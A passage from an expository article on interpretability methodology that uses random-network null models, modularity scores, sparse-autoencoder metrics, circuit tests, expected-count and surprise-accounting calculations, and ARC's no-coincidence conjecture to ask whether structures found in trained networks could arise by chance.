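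n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the group / total weight attached to the group's units)

All weights count as positive, and a connection inside a group counts once for each of its ends. For example, suppose units a and b are joined by a connection of weight 5, c and d by another of weight 5, and b and c by one of weight 1. For the groups {a, b} and {c, d}, the n-cut is 1/11 + 1/11, or about 0.18. For {a, c} and {b, d}, every connection crosses between the groups, so the n-cut is 2. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's weight that leaves it, which is about 9 per cent for the first grouping and 100 per cent for the second.

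Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues used a fast approximate method. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Towards the end of training, they pruned the networks by gradually setting 90 per cent of the weights to zero. They then compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

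*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024), a dissertation that includes this work, gives results for ten networks of each kind, each divided into ten groups and compared with 320 shuffles. Some networks had dropout, which switches off random units during training.

| Training | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
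| MNIST | 7.14 | 7.40 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST with dropout | 6.69 | 7.42 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.98 | 7.26 | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST with dropout | 6.46 | 7.34 | 10 of 10 |

The differences are reliable but small. On MNIST without dropout, the gap of 0.26 is about seven times the standard deviation among shuffles. Yet the average share of weight that leaves a group falls only from 74 to 71 per cent, so the groups are far from separate modules. The result also depends on the number of groups. With two groups, none of the 40 networks beat all of its shuffles.

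Pruning might have caused the effect by leaving a modular pattern of non-zero connections. Filan checked this with a stricter null model that keeps every zero in place and shuffles only the remaining weights. In the networks he shows, the copies shuffled this way were more modular than ordinary shuffled copies but less modular than the trained network. Both the pattern of connections and the weights on them therefore contribute to the modularity.

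He also trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not memorise the labels, and none of the 20 was more modular than all 50 of its shuffles. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks without dropout memorised the labels, and each was more modular than all its shuffles. Modularity seems to develop when a network learns something, even if the data contain nothing meaningful. It can therefore be evidence that a network was trained, but not of what the training images showed.

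The findings for convolutional networks are mixed. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet were reliably more modular than 99 out of 100 shuffles. VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually were not, unless they were trained with both pruning and dropout. In an earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which used 320 shuffles, only one of ten CIFAR-10 networks was more modular than all of its shuffles, and five were less modular than all of theirs.

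When Filan and colleagues shuffled a convolutional network, they kept the grid of weights between each pair of channels intact and changed only which channels it connected. Every shuffled copy therefore contains the same edge detectors as the original. Comparing the original with this null model can show whether the wiring between filters is unusual, but not whether an edge detector is.

Another weakness of the n-cut is that rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can change it without changing the network's output. A difference in n-cut can therefore partly reflect how the network happens to distribute its weight between layers.

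### Describable features in random transformers

A null model can also show that a score is poor. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, examined sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one concept. In the main experiments, the autoencoder could use 32 directions to rebuild each activation vector, from a list 64 times as long as the vector.

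Heap and colleagues trained such autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- a model with bell-curve weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained word vectors and output weights left in place
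- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared

To score a feature, another language model described the texts that activated it, then used this description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

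One possible reason is that random weights preserve much of the structure of their input. If a token's vector is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of transformed directions, and an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in small artificial examples. They also found signs that random layers can make activations sparser than their inputs, but did not settle which effect matters more.

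They then measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. If p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, the token entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A feature that responds only to the token "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The control had high entropy everywhere, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of training. Only the trained models had a group of features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

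This supports several researchers' reply to the paper, that the features of trained and random models differ in kind. A feature that responds to a single word is the easiest to describe, so a random model can get high scores without containing anything more abstract. In the samples from Heap and colleagues, features in random models responded to "small", "tasks" or "Stark", while one in the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores fail to show what autoencoders learn from training, not that they learn nothing from it. They also cite an earlier experiment on one-layer transformers by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, in which such scores did separate trained models from random ones.

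A trained network and a random one may have different structures even when they score the same. For example, a test for tree detectors that rewards any response to green could give the same score to a network that detects trees and one that only responds to green.

### Random subcircuits and random networks

Another option is to leave the trained network as it is and choose a random part of it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did this for six subcircuits that other researchers had described in transformers. Two were programs that Tracr had compiled into weights. The other four came from trained models, and performed these tasks:

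- induction
- choosing which of two names should come next in a sentence
- completing "from 1517 to 15" with a later year
- naming the next variable in a piece of program documentation

For each task, Shi and colleagues built 100 random subcircuits by following random paths from the model's input to its output. They tested whether the known subcircuit reproduced the whole model's behaviour better than at least 90 per cent of the random ones. The subcircuits for names and years passed this test even when the random ones contained 90 per cent of the model's connections. Those for induction and documentation passed when the random ones contained 30 per cent.

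They also removed each known subcircuit and compared the damage with that from removing a random subcircuit of the same size. Removing the known subcircuit did more damage in all four tasks when the random one came from the rest of the model, but in only three when it came from the whole model. The exception was the documentation subcircuit.

Stricter tests compared each known subcircuit with an ideal one at this stage, rather than with random subcircuits. An ideal subcircuit should do as well as the full model, contain everything relevant to the task, and have no unnecessary connections. The two compiled programs met all three requirements. The induction subcircuit met the last two, the documentation subcircuit met only the last, and the other two met none. Removing about half the connections in the subcircuit that handles years would not make it less faithful to the model.

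These tests show that the known subcircuits are special parts of their own networks, but they don't show whether a random network would contain something similar. Random paths are also a fairly easy baseline to beat, because researchers found the known subcircuits through a long search. A fairer comparison would run the same search on a network that lacks the algorithm.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) made a comparison with a random network in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their method, ACDC, works backwards from a model's output, deleting each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen amount. They compared ACDC with two older methods, one that learns which components to keep and one that ranks components by estimated importance. The test model had two layers of eight attention heads each and could do induction.

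Conmy and colleagues created a "reset network" by permuting parts of the matrices in each attention layer and the constants in any other layers. This destroyed the model's ability to do induction but kept properties such as the average size of its activations. They then ran all three searches on the reset network and measured how closely the resulting subcircuits could imitate the original trained model.

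All three methods came much closer when they searched the trained model, so all of them were detecting something that training had produced. But the two older methods also improved their imitation inside the reset network, especially when they replaced deleted values with zero. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that those methods are more prone to finding subcircuits that do not exist. The evidence comes from one task on one small model, but it shows that the same null model can give different results depending on how freely a method searches.

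### A formula for random singular values

For some measurements, one can calculate what a random network would give instead of sampling random networks. One example is the singular values of a weight matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches its main input directions. In 1967, Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how these values are distributed for large random matrices.

Take a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at least n. Suppose that its weights are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Almost all of its singular values s then lie between

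s₋ = σ(√m − √n) and s₊ = σ(√m + √n)

and their density in this range is

√((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (πσ²ns)

The formula becomes exact as the matrix grows with its proportions fixed. The weights don't have to follow a bell curve, but if a few of them are extremely large, the largest singular value can exceed the formula's upper limit.

For a 400×400 matrix with σ = 0.05, the range runs from 0 to 2. Now suppose that training adds a pattern of strength θ, which reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. If θ is greater than σ√n, here 1, a singular value separates from the rest and appears near

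θ + σ²n/θ

A pattern of strength 2 produces an outlier near 2.5, but a pattern of strength 0.8 produces none. A matrix can therefore match the formula and still contain learned structure.

An outlier shows that the weights are not independent draws with mean zero, but the cause may be trivial. If the average weight in this matrix is 0.01, that alone is a pattern of strength 400 × 0.01 = 4 and produces an outlier near 4.25. Random matrices with the same mean would also have this outlier. A single weight of size 3 produces an outlier near 3.3, which would remain after shuffling. The formula therefore works best alongside the other null models.

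Comparing singular values can also miss a detector completely. For example, one unit's 400 weights might form a perfect template of a tree, while all the other units have weights drawn from a bell curve. Rotating all the rows of the matrix together does not change its singular values, and a rotated set of bell-curve rows is just as probable as the original. The distribution of the singular values therefore depends on the template's overall size but not its pattern, so it is the same for a perfect tree as for a meaningless row of the same size.

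In real networks, the formula fits some matrices much better than others. Martin and Mahoney (2021) found in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* that smaller and older networks often had a random-looking bulk of singular values with a few outliers. In larger networks such as AlexNet, the distribution had a long tail with no clear edge. The formula clearly doesn't describe those matrices, but they have no small set of outliers for an analyst to examine.

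### How distance can look like design

A dispute in biology shows how a reasonable null model can make ordinary structure look significant. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (*Network Motifs*, 2002) looked for small wiring patterns that occur more often in real networks than in random ones. They called these patterns motifs and suggested that they were basic building blocks. They made their random networks by rewiring the real ones at random while keeping the number of incoming and outgoing connections at every node.

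One motif was the feed-forward loop, in which A connects to B, B connects to C, and A connects directly to C. Milo and colleagues counted 125 such loops in a map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The random networks had 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 10.

In a comment on this work, Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) pointed out that neurons connect more often to nearby cells than to distant ones. If A is near B and B is near C, then A is probably near C as well, so triangles form even if they serve no purpose. They built artificial networks whose nodes were more likely to connect to nearby nodes. These networks also seemed to have significant motifs when compared with the same null model.

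The effect can be very large. If 1,000 people stand in a circle and each knows the two nearest people on each side, there are 1,000 groups of three who all know each other. In a random network where everyone also knows four people, the average number is about 4.5, and the difference comes entirely from where people are standing.

A better null model would account for the distance between neurons. If three neurons form a triangle and each connection is equally likely to point either way, six of the eight possible arrangements are feed-forward loops and two are cycles. Distance alone therefore predicts three feed-forward loops for every cycle. Itzkovitz and Alon (2005), in *Subgraphs and Network Motifs in Geometric Networks*, used ratios like this and concluded that distance could not account for all the motifs in neuronal networks.

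In an artificial network, layers can cause the same error. Suppose a network has five layers of 100 units, and each unit connects to each unit in the next layer with probability 0.1. On average, it will contain about 9,800 cases in which two units both connect to the same two others. Randomly rewiring the whole network, keeping each unit's number of incoming and outgoing connections but ignoring the layers, leaves only about 2,400. The original therefore seems to contain four times as many of these patterns as chance would produce, even though all its connections are random. Shuffling connections only between the same two layers, as Filan and colleagues did with weights, removes the excess.

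## How unlikely a given structure is by chance

Once the null model is fixed, one can replace Jenner's "extremely unlikely" with a number. The natural starting point is the expected count, the average number of times a structure would appear by chance in one random network:

expected count = number of placements × probability that one placement matches

"Placement" means the same here as in an automated search, and a placement matches if its weights are close enough to the intended pattern. The formula holds even when placements share weights, because averages add whether or not the placements are independent. The expected count is also an upper limit on the probability that the structure appears at all. For example, if 1,000 random networks contain two copies in total, at most two of those networks contain the structure.

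### One edge filter, then eight

Take a convolutional layer that connects 64 channels to 64 others. Each pair of channels has its own 3×3 grid of weights, or slice, so the layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 slices. As a template, take an edge filter with 1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and −1 on the right. The match between a slice w and the template t is the cosine of the angle between them:

c = (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₉t₉) / (‖w‖ ‖t‖)

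where ‖w‖ measures the size of the weights, as in the composition score. A perfect copy scores 1, whatever its overall size. Suppose an analyst accepts any slice with c of at least 0.9.

If the nine weights are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, the slice is equally likely to point in any direction in nine-dimensional space. The cosine then has density (35/32)(1 − c²)³, which gives

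P(c ≥ 0.9) = (35/32) ∫ (1 − c²)³ dc from 0.9 to 1 ≈ 0.000194

We can check this by factoring 1 − c² into (1 − c)(1 + c). Over this range, 1 + c lies between 1.9 and 2, so the answer must lie between 0.000188 and 0.000219.

The expected number of matches in a random layer is 4,096 × 0.000194, or about 0.8, and 55 per cent of random layers contain at least one. If the analyst would have accepted an edge in any of eight orientations, the expected number is about 6. A single edge filter is therefore very weak evidence of training.

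Now suppose the structure has four lower units and two upper units, where each unit is a whole channel and each upper unit reads all four lower ones. It has eight slices, each with its own template. The number of placements is

64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 64 × 63 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰

The probability that all eight slices match by chance is 0.000194⁸, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁰, so the expected number of chance matches is about 10⁻¹⁹. A composition of eight individually unremarkable filters is therefore very strong evidence against this null model.

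The result is extremely sensitive to the tolerance, however:

| Cosine required | Chance that one slice matches | Expected matches for one template in the layer | Expected copies of the eight-slice structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00019 | 0.8 | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0.8 | 0.0027 | 11 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.7 | 0.012 | 50 | 0.00003 |
| 0.6 | 0.033 | 137 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 289 | 38 |

At a required cosine of 0.5, an average random layer has 38 copies of the structure. Larger structures are not always rarer. Attaching another lower unit by a single slice multiplies the number of possible placements by 60 and the probability of each by the chance of one match. The expected number of copies therefore falls by a factor of about 86 if the required cosine is 0.9, but doubles if it is 0.6. Dense connections do more than a large number of units to make a structure improbable.

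The expected count also depends on the null model. Suppose one in a hundred of the trained network's slices matched each template. If the random networks were made only by shuffling whole slices among the channels, the expected count at 0.9 would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹⁹.

The choice of implementation map can also make chance matches more likely. If superposition spreads a lower-layer feature over all 64 channels, the relevant slice is a weighted sum of 64 slices. Random 3×3 slices span all nine dimensions, so an analyst who allows any weighting can reproduce any 3×3 template exactly, including every edge filter, from a random layer.

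### Patterns chosen after looking

The figure of 10⁻¹⁹ applies only if the analyst chose the eight templates before examining the network. More often, people notice a pattern first and then ask how improbable it was, though many other patterns would have impressed them just as much.

A coincidence that takes n bits to state is only remarkable if its probability is far below 2⁻ⁿ. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gave the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to specify and should occur 1 per cent of the time. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities with descriptions of that length, so about 10 of them should occur by chance and need no explanation.

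Each extra bit of description doubles the number of patterns that the analyst might have reported, which suggests a correction:

corrected count = expected count × 2^(bits needed to describe the pattern)

If each of the eight templates comes from a standard list of 16, naming them takes 4 bits each, or 32 bits in all. The corrected count is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the structure is still very unlikely to occur by chance.

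But if the analyst copied the templates from the network itself, the correction is much larger. Specifying one direction in nine dimensions to within a cosine of 0.9 takes at least 12.3 bits, because a random slice has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching it. Eight templates take 98.7 bits, and 63 bits are enough to raise an expected count of 10⁻¹⁹ to 1. The corrected count is about 6 × 10¹⁰, which is the number of placements. This is the expected result, because every placement in every random network matches a description copied from that placement.

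The correction is conservative, since nobody would have noticed all 2³² alternatives. It also depends on the language of the description. The correction should count the bits needed to specify a pattern of weights. The length of an English phrase such as "tree detector" doesn't give that number, because nobody has a short translation from the phrase to the weights. An analyst who fixes the pattern in advance avoids the problem.

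### Surprise accounting

The same bookkeeping can also compare explanations. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* measures surprise in bits, so that an event of probability p has −log₂ p of them, and adds two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first amount covers everything in the explanation that is due to chance. The second covers how unlikely the observed fact remains if the explanation is true.

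ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight binary inputs. Its two halves read the same inputs and feed a final OR gate. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Explanation (bits) | Remaining (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR, which gives TRUE for three of its four inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
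| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has AND, the other has OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row is hardly an improvement, because noticing the NOT gates takes 15 bits and raises the probability of TRUE for each input only from 75 to 78 per cent. But together with the last observation, it shows that the bottom half computes the negation of the top half. Since a statement or its negation is always true, this fully explains why the output is always TRUE.

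Here the best explanation is also a proof, though it needn't be. ARC suggests judging when to stop looking by comparing the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the fact. The circuit's designer had chosen the top half at random and negated it to make the bottom half, so there was nothing more to find.

For the eight slices, surprise accounting gives the same answer as the corrected count. Without an explanation, the match at one particular placement has 98.7 bits of surprise. The explanation takes about 68 bits, 36 to name the placement and 32 to name the templates. It therefore saves about 31 bits, and 2⁻³¹ is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

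ARC has not found a way to settle how many bits to assign to each part of a structure. Specifying the OR gate takes 1 bit only because the example assumes that every gate is either AND or OR. If it could be any of the 16 possible functions of two bits, specifying it would take 4 bits. Hilton acknowledged that this choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary and that the problem remains unresolved.

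He also distinguished surprise accounting from minimum description length, a standard way to choose the simplest model of data. Given the 256 outputs, minimum description length would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting keeps the original circuit and is used to explain why it behaves as it does.

### Why simple functions are more common

The calculation so far gives the probability of one particular set of weights. Jenner's claim is about anything that detects trees, so the relevant probability is the sum over all sets of weights that would do so. This sum can be far larger than the probability of any one set, especially if the task is simple.

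A single unit is enough to show the effect. Suppose a unit reads two binary inputs, "trunk" and "foliage", and fires if its weighted sum is above zero. If the two weights and the constant are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, one can work out how often it computes each function:

| What the unit computes | Random unit | If all 16 functions were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
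| The same answer for every input | 55% | 12.5% |
| One of the inputs, or its negation | 19% | 25% |
| Trunk AND foliage | 1.5% | 6.25% |
| XOR | 0% | 6.25% |

The imbalance is much larger with more inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions of seven bits, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Yet a unit with seven binary inputs and no constant never fires if all seven weights are negative, which happens on average in one of every 128 random units.

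In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued that deep networks have a similar bias. They proposed an approximate upper limit on the probability that random weights produce a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(b − aK)

where K estimates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b do not depend on f. Functions with short descriptions can be common, while those with long descriptions have to be rare. Because this is an upper limit, a particular simple function may still be rare.

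Scherlis and Belrose (2025) review related evidence in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Damien Teney and colleagues found that randomly initialised networks represent very simple functions. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues repeatedly drew random weights until a network fit its training examples. On the very simple tasks they tried, these networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained in the ordinary way. Chris Mingard and colleagues reported evidence that ordinary training approximates this sampling, so that among the functions that fit the data, it tends to find those that random networks produce most often.

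Finding a simple algorithm is weaker evidence than the expected count for one wiring suggests, because many wirings can implement it. A unit that responds to greenness needs little more than weights of the right sign on the colour channels. A part that responds to trunks below foliage, but not to a brown floor below a green wall, needs many weights to have the right values, so random networks should produce it much less often. But many trained "tree detectors" may be closer to the greenness unit, and counting the wirings that detect trees requires first deciding how good a detector has to be.

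### The probability of a whole trained network

One can start from a trained network and estimate how much of the surrounding space of weights behaves the same way, which avoids listing wirings. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability that weights drawn from the network's initialisation distribution would fall in this region around the trained weights.

To compare behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible output and grows as they differ. The region contains every point that one can reach from the trained weights in a straight line without the average divergence exceeding a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The basic method has four steps:

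1. Pick a random direction from the trained weights.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff.
3. Add up the probability density along the line, counting distant points more heavily because there is more space further out.
4. Repeat for many directions and average.

The average is correct in principle, but an estimate from a finite sample is nearly always much too small. The volume of a region in n dimensions grows as rⁿ, so with 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends just 1 per cent further counts about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much under a uniform distribution. A few rare directions therefore determine the average, and a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose used statistics that the training algorithm already keeps to sample more often from directions along which behaviour changes slowly, and corrected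 for the uneven sampling. This raised the estimates considerably.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated the probability of drawing such a network at random as

1 / 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

which is 1 divided by a number with 360 million zeros. Spread over about 31 million parameters, that is a factor of roughly 400 billion for each. The eight matching slices came to a factor of only about 2.6 for each of their 72 weights, because a cosine of 0.9 is a loose requirement.

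This is by far the largest improbability reported here for a trained network, but it is only indirectly relevant to a tree detector. It covers everything Pythia 31M does, from spelling to grammar, and can't be divided among the parts. Even in a network that contains an ordinary induction head, most of the improbability might come from memorised phrases.

The figure also covers only one neighbourhood, leaving out weights elsewhere that produce the same behaviour. Counting reorderings of the hidden units would change it little, since even six layers of 1,024 units have only about 10¹⁵'⁸⁰⁰ orderings, but entirely different solutions might matter more. Even for this neighbourhood, Scherlis and Belrose do not know how close their estimate is to the truth, and they expect it to be too low.

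Behaviour here means behaviour on a particular dataset. The Pythia estimate used 20 passages of text, with 10,926 tokens in total, to measure the divergence, so a change that affected only other texts would not have counted. Within the tested range, the probability was roughly proportional to the cutoff raised to the power n/2. Raising the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.1 nats would therefore remove about 15 million of the 360 million zeros after the decimal point.

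The exact behaviour of a random network can be very improbable, just as any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is, so a tiny probability is not remarkable in itself. Comparing the probabilities of different networks is more informative. In both models that Scherlis and Belrose followed through training, the estimated probability tended to fall as the network learned.

They also trained an image classifier to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set. By the end of training, it had a smaller neighbourhood than a normally trained classifier, even when they measured both on ordinary held-out images, though its neighbourhood had been larger for much of training. The result supports using this probability as a measure of how complicated a network's behaviour is, but a complicated network need not contain a recognisable algorithm.

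### Does every outrageous coincidence have a reason?

Jenner infers that if a structure would almost never arise by chance, something about training explains it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar general principle, that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

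The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone and different inputs always give different outputs. Take a circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a verifier V, a program that runs in polynomial time and receives a circuit together with some advice, such that:

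- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept

The advice is supposed to point out the structure that explains P. For a circuit that flips every bit, the advice could be one sentence long, because an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones.

To see why P is so improbable, treat a random circuit as a random rearrangement of all the 3n-bit strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is roughly

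(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 20 this is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. The correction for choosing the pattern afterwards also applies here, because someone might have searched every circuit for one with P. ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers of n three-bit gates. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ of these, so none of them should have P by chance. For n = 10 the correction would outweigh the improbability, so the argument needs n to be fairly large.

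The bit-flipping circuit has P, and a random draw could produce it. The estimate fails for such circuits because they don't behave like random rearrangements, and ARC's intuition is that only circuits that don't behave this way can have P. When its researchers looked at small circuits drawn at random from those with P, the structure responsible was obvious. They do not know whether this is also true of large circuits.

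### A weaker relative of NP = coNP

A single input that violates P is enough to prove that a circuit lacks it. Proving that a circuit has P is harder, because there may be no short proof that all 2²ⁿ inputs satisfy it. Problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs make up the class coNP, and those whose "yes" answers have such proofs make up NP. Most complexity theorists think the two classes are different.

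If V had to reject every circuit without P, instead of 99 per cent of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC also thinks is false. The weaker requirement allows V to accept a circuit that merely looks as if it could have P. For example, if a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n, only 2ⁿ cases matter. Each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V can accept all circuits of this form without checking them, since they are a tiny fraction of the total.

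Earlier versions of the conjecture turned out to be too easy. ARC first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could test for this without advice by trying a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit also compute a constant function most of the time, in the same way as the random unit with two inputs, so always outputting 1 wasn't an outrageous coincidence. A version about graphs with far too many triangles was true, but Hilton considered the reason relatively uninteresting.

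Some critics doubt the principle itself, because many mathematical facts, such as how long a particular small program runs, may have no explanation shorter than the calculation that confirms them. Hilton replied that these are ordinary coincidences of the 10-bit kind, whereas P is so improbable that it should not occur by chance in any circuit. This answers the critics' examples, but the claim that no outrageous coincidence lacks an explanation is still an intuition.

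*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from March 2025, shows that under an extra assumption one could replace the 99 per cent with any fixed share below 100 per cent of the circuits without P, though the advice and running time might grow exponentially as the share of errors shrinks. The post leans towards the conjecture being false, partly because this stronger version seems less believable. Hilton found the stronger version plausible but saw no reason to accept the extra assumption.

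The conjecture would be very hard to refute, because a refutation would prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P ≠ NP. It may also be impossible to prove, since ARC suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it. There might always be some circuit that has property P by chance, and no way to rule that out.

Even if the conjecture is true, it would support only part of Jenner's intuition. It would mean that a short piece of advice exists for every circuit with P, but finding that advice could be infeasible. ARC also points out that the advice might not describe structure in any natural sense, and ARC does not expect explanations of neural networks to be understandable to humans. The result is also about reversible circuits and would not automatically apply to networks with learned weights.

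The principle is still part of the programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), although ARC's main effort shifted in 2025 to estimating what networks output, as its *Competing with sampling* describes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by one of ARC's researchers, proposes that certain kinds of compression are the best way to communicate structure. For instance, the game-playing network AlphaZero would look extremely improbable as a random draw, but the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce it. The overview acknowledges that ARC has no non-trivial case that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

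In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had refuted a different ARC conjecture, about how far mechanistic estimates can outperform random sampling. This only slightly lowered their confidence in the conjectures they hold more deeply. The counterexample does not concern reversible circuits, and the no-coincidence conjecture remains open.

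## Detectors and algorithms in untrained networks

In networks with random weights, researchers have found accurate image classifiers, procedures for adding numbers, and units that respond more strongly to faces than to other images. These are the strongest apparent counterexamples to Jenner's rarity claim. They also seem to conflict with the expected count for eight matching edge filters, which suggests that a random network will almost never contain even a moderately complex detector. How much they count against Jenner's claim depends on whether the random weights already had the structure or the researchers supplied it by searching.

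### Units that prefer faces

Baek and colleagues looked for face-selective units among the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer of each untrained AlexNet. They used 200 grey-scale images from each of six classes (faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs), matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to each of the other classes, according to a rank-sum test with p below 0.001. This test ranks the responses to two classes together and checks whether one class tends to rank higher. About 250 units in each network qualified.

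If no unit had a real preference, at most about 22 would qualify by luck (43,264 × 0.0005, because half of the 0.001 covers units that respond less to faces). The preferences are therefore real, but they can be slight. Imagine pairing every face with every chair and counting how often the face gets the higher response. For a unit with no preference, this share averages one half, with a standard deviation of

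√(401 / (12 × 200 × 200)) ≈ 0.029

A unit passes the test if it responds more strongly to faces in roughly 60 per cent of comparisons, which is about 3.3 standard deviations above one half. Many units probably exceeded this minimum, since their average selectivity was comparable to that of face-selective neurons in monkeys.

Baek and colleagues also checked whether the units merely responded to parts of faces. They used scrambled faces, with small patches moved around, and "texforms", which keep a face's local texture but destroy its overall arrangement. The units responded more to whole faces than to either kind of control image, and no more to the control images than to other objects. They also responded less to upside-down faces than to upright ones.

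However, the same filter could be selective at one position in the image and not at another, so Baek and colleagues counted each of a channel's 169 positions as a separate unit. All these positions share the same weights, in this layer and every earlier one. Apart from effects at the image's edges, a face-selective unit can therefore have the same wiring as a unit that isn't selective. Nobody could distinguish two such units by their structure, because selectivity also depends on what the test images show at each position.

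Faces also seem to be a favourable case. Baek and colleagues tested random networks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and found selective units for only 39, even by a fairly mild standard of selectivity. These tended to be classes with a simple, distinctive shape, such as the daisy-like gazania.

Later studies used stricter tests. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, required the difference between average responses to be more than seven times its estimated error, then tested the selected units on a separate set of images. All 36 trained networks had units that passed, but none of 20 untrained ones met the standard across faces, bodies and scenes. With a threshold of three, some untrained units qualified, but their preferences did not consistently carry over to the new images. Janini and Cichy (2026), in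 *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found the same failure in an untrained ResNet-50, which has a different design.

The studies still conflict. Baek and colleagues tested their units on new faces from four sources, and the units still preferred faces. They also found more face-selective units before training than after, whereas *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports substantially fewer category-selective units in an untrained AlexNet than in trained networks. The stricter tests suggest that robust face units are uncommon in random networks, but finding none in a sample of 20 shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that their share is below about 14 per cent.

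### Units that prefer a number

Researchers have also found units that seem to respond to the number of objects in an image. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) examines a test that Nasr and colleagues used on a network trained to recognise objects. The test images showed 1 to 30 objects in three styles: dots of random size, dots with the same total area and density for every number, and assorted shapes spread over the same area. A unit counted as number-selective if its response varied significantly with the number but not with the style, and the style did not change the effect of the number.

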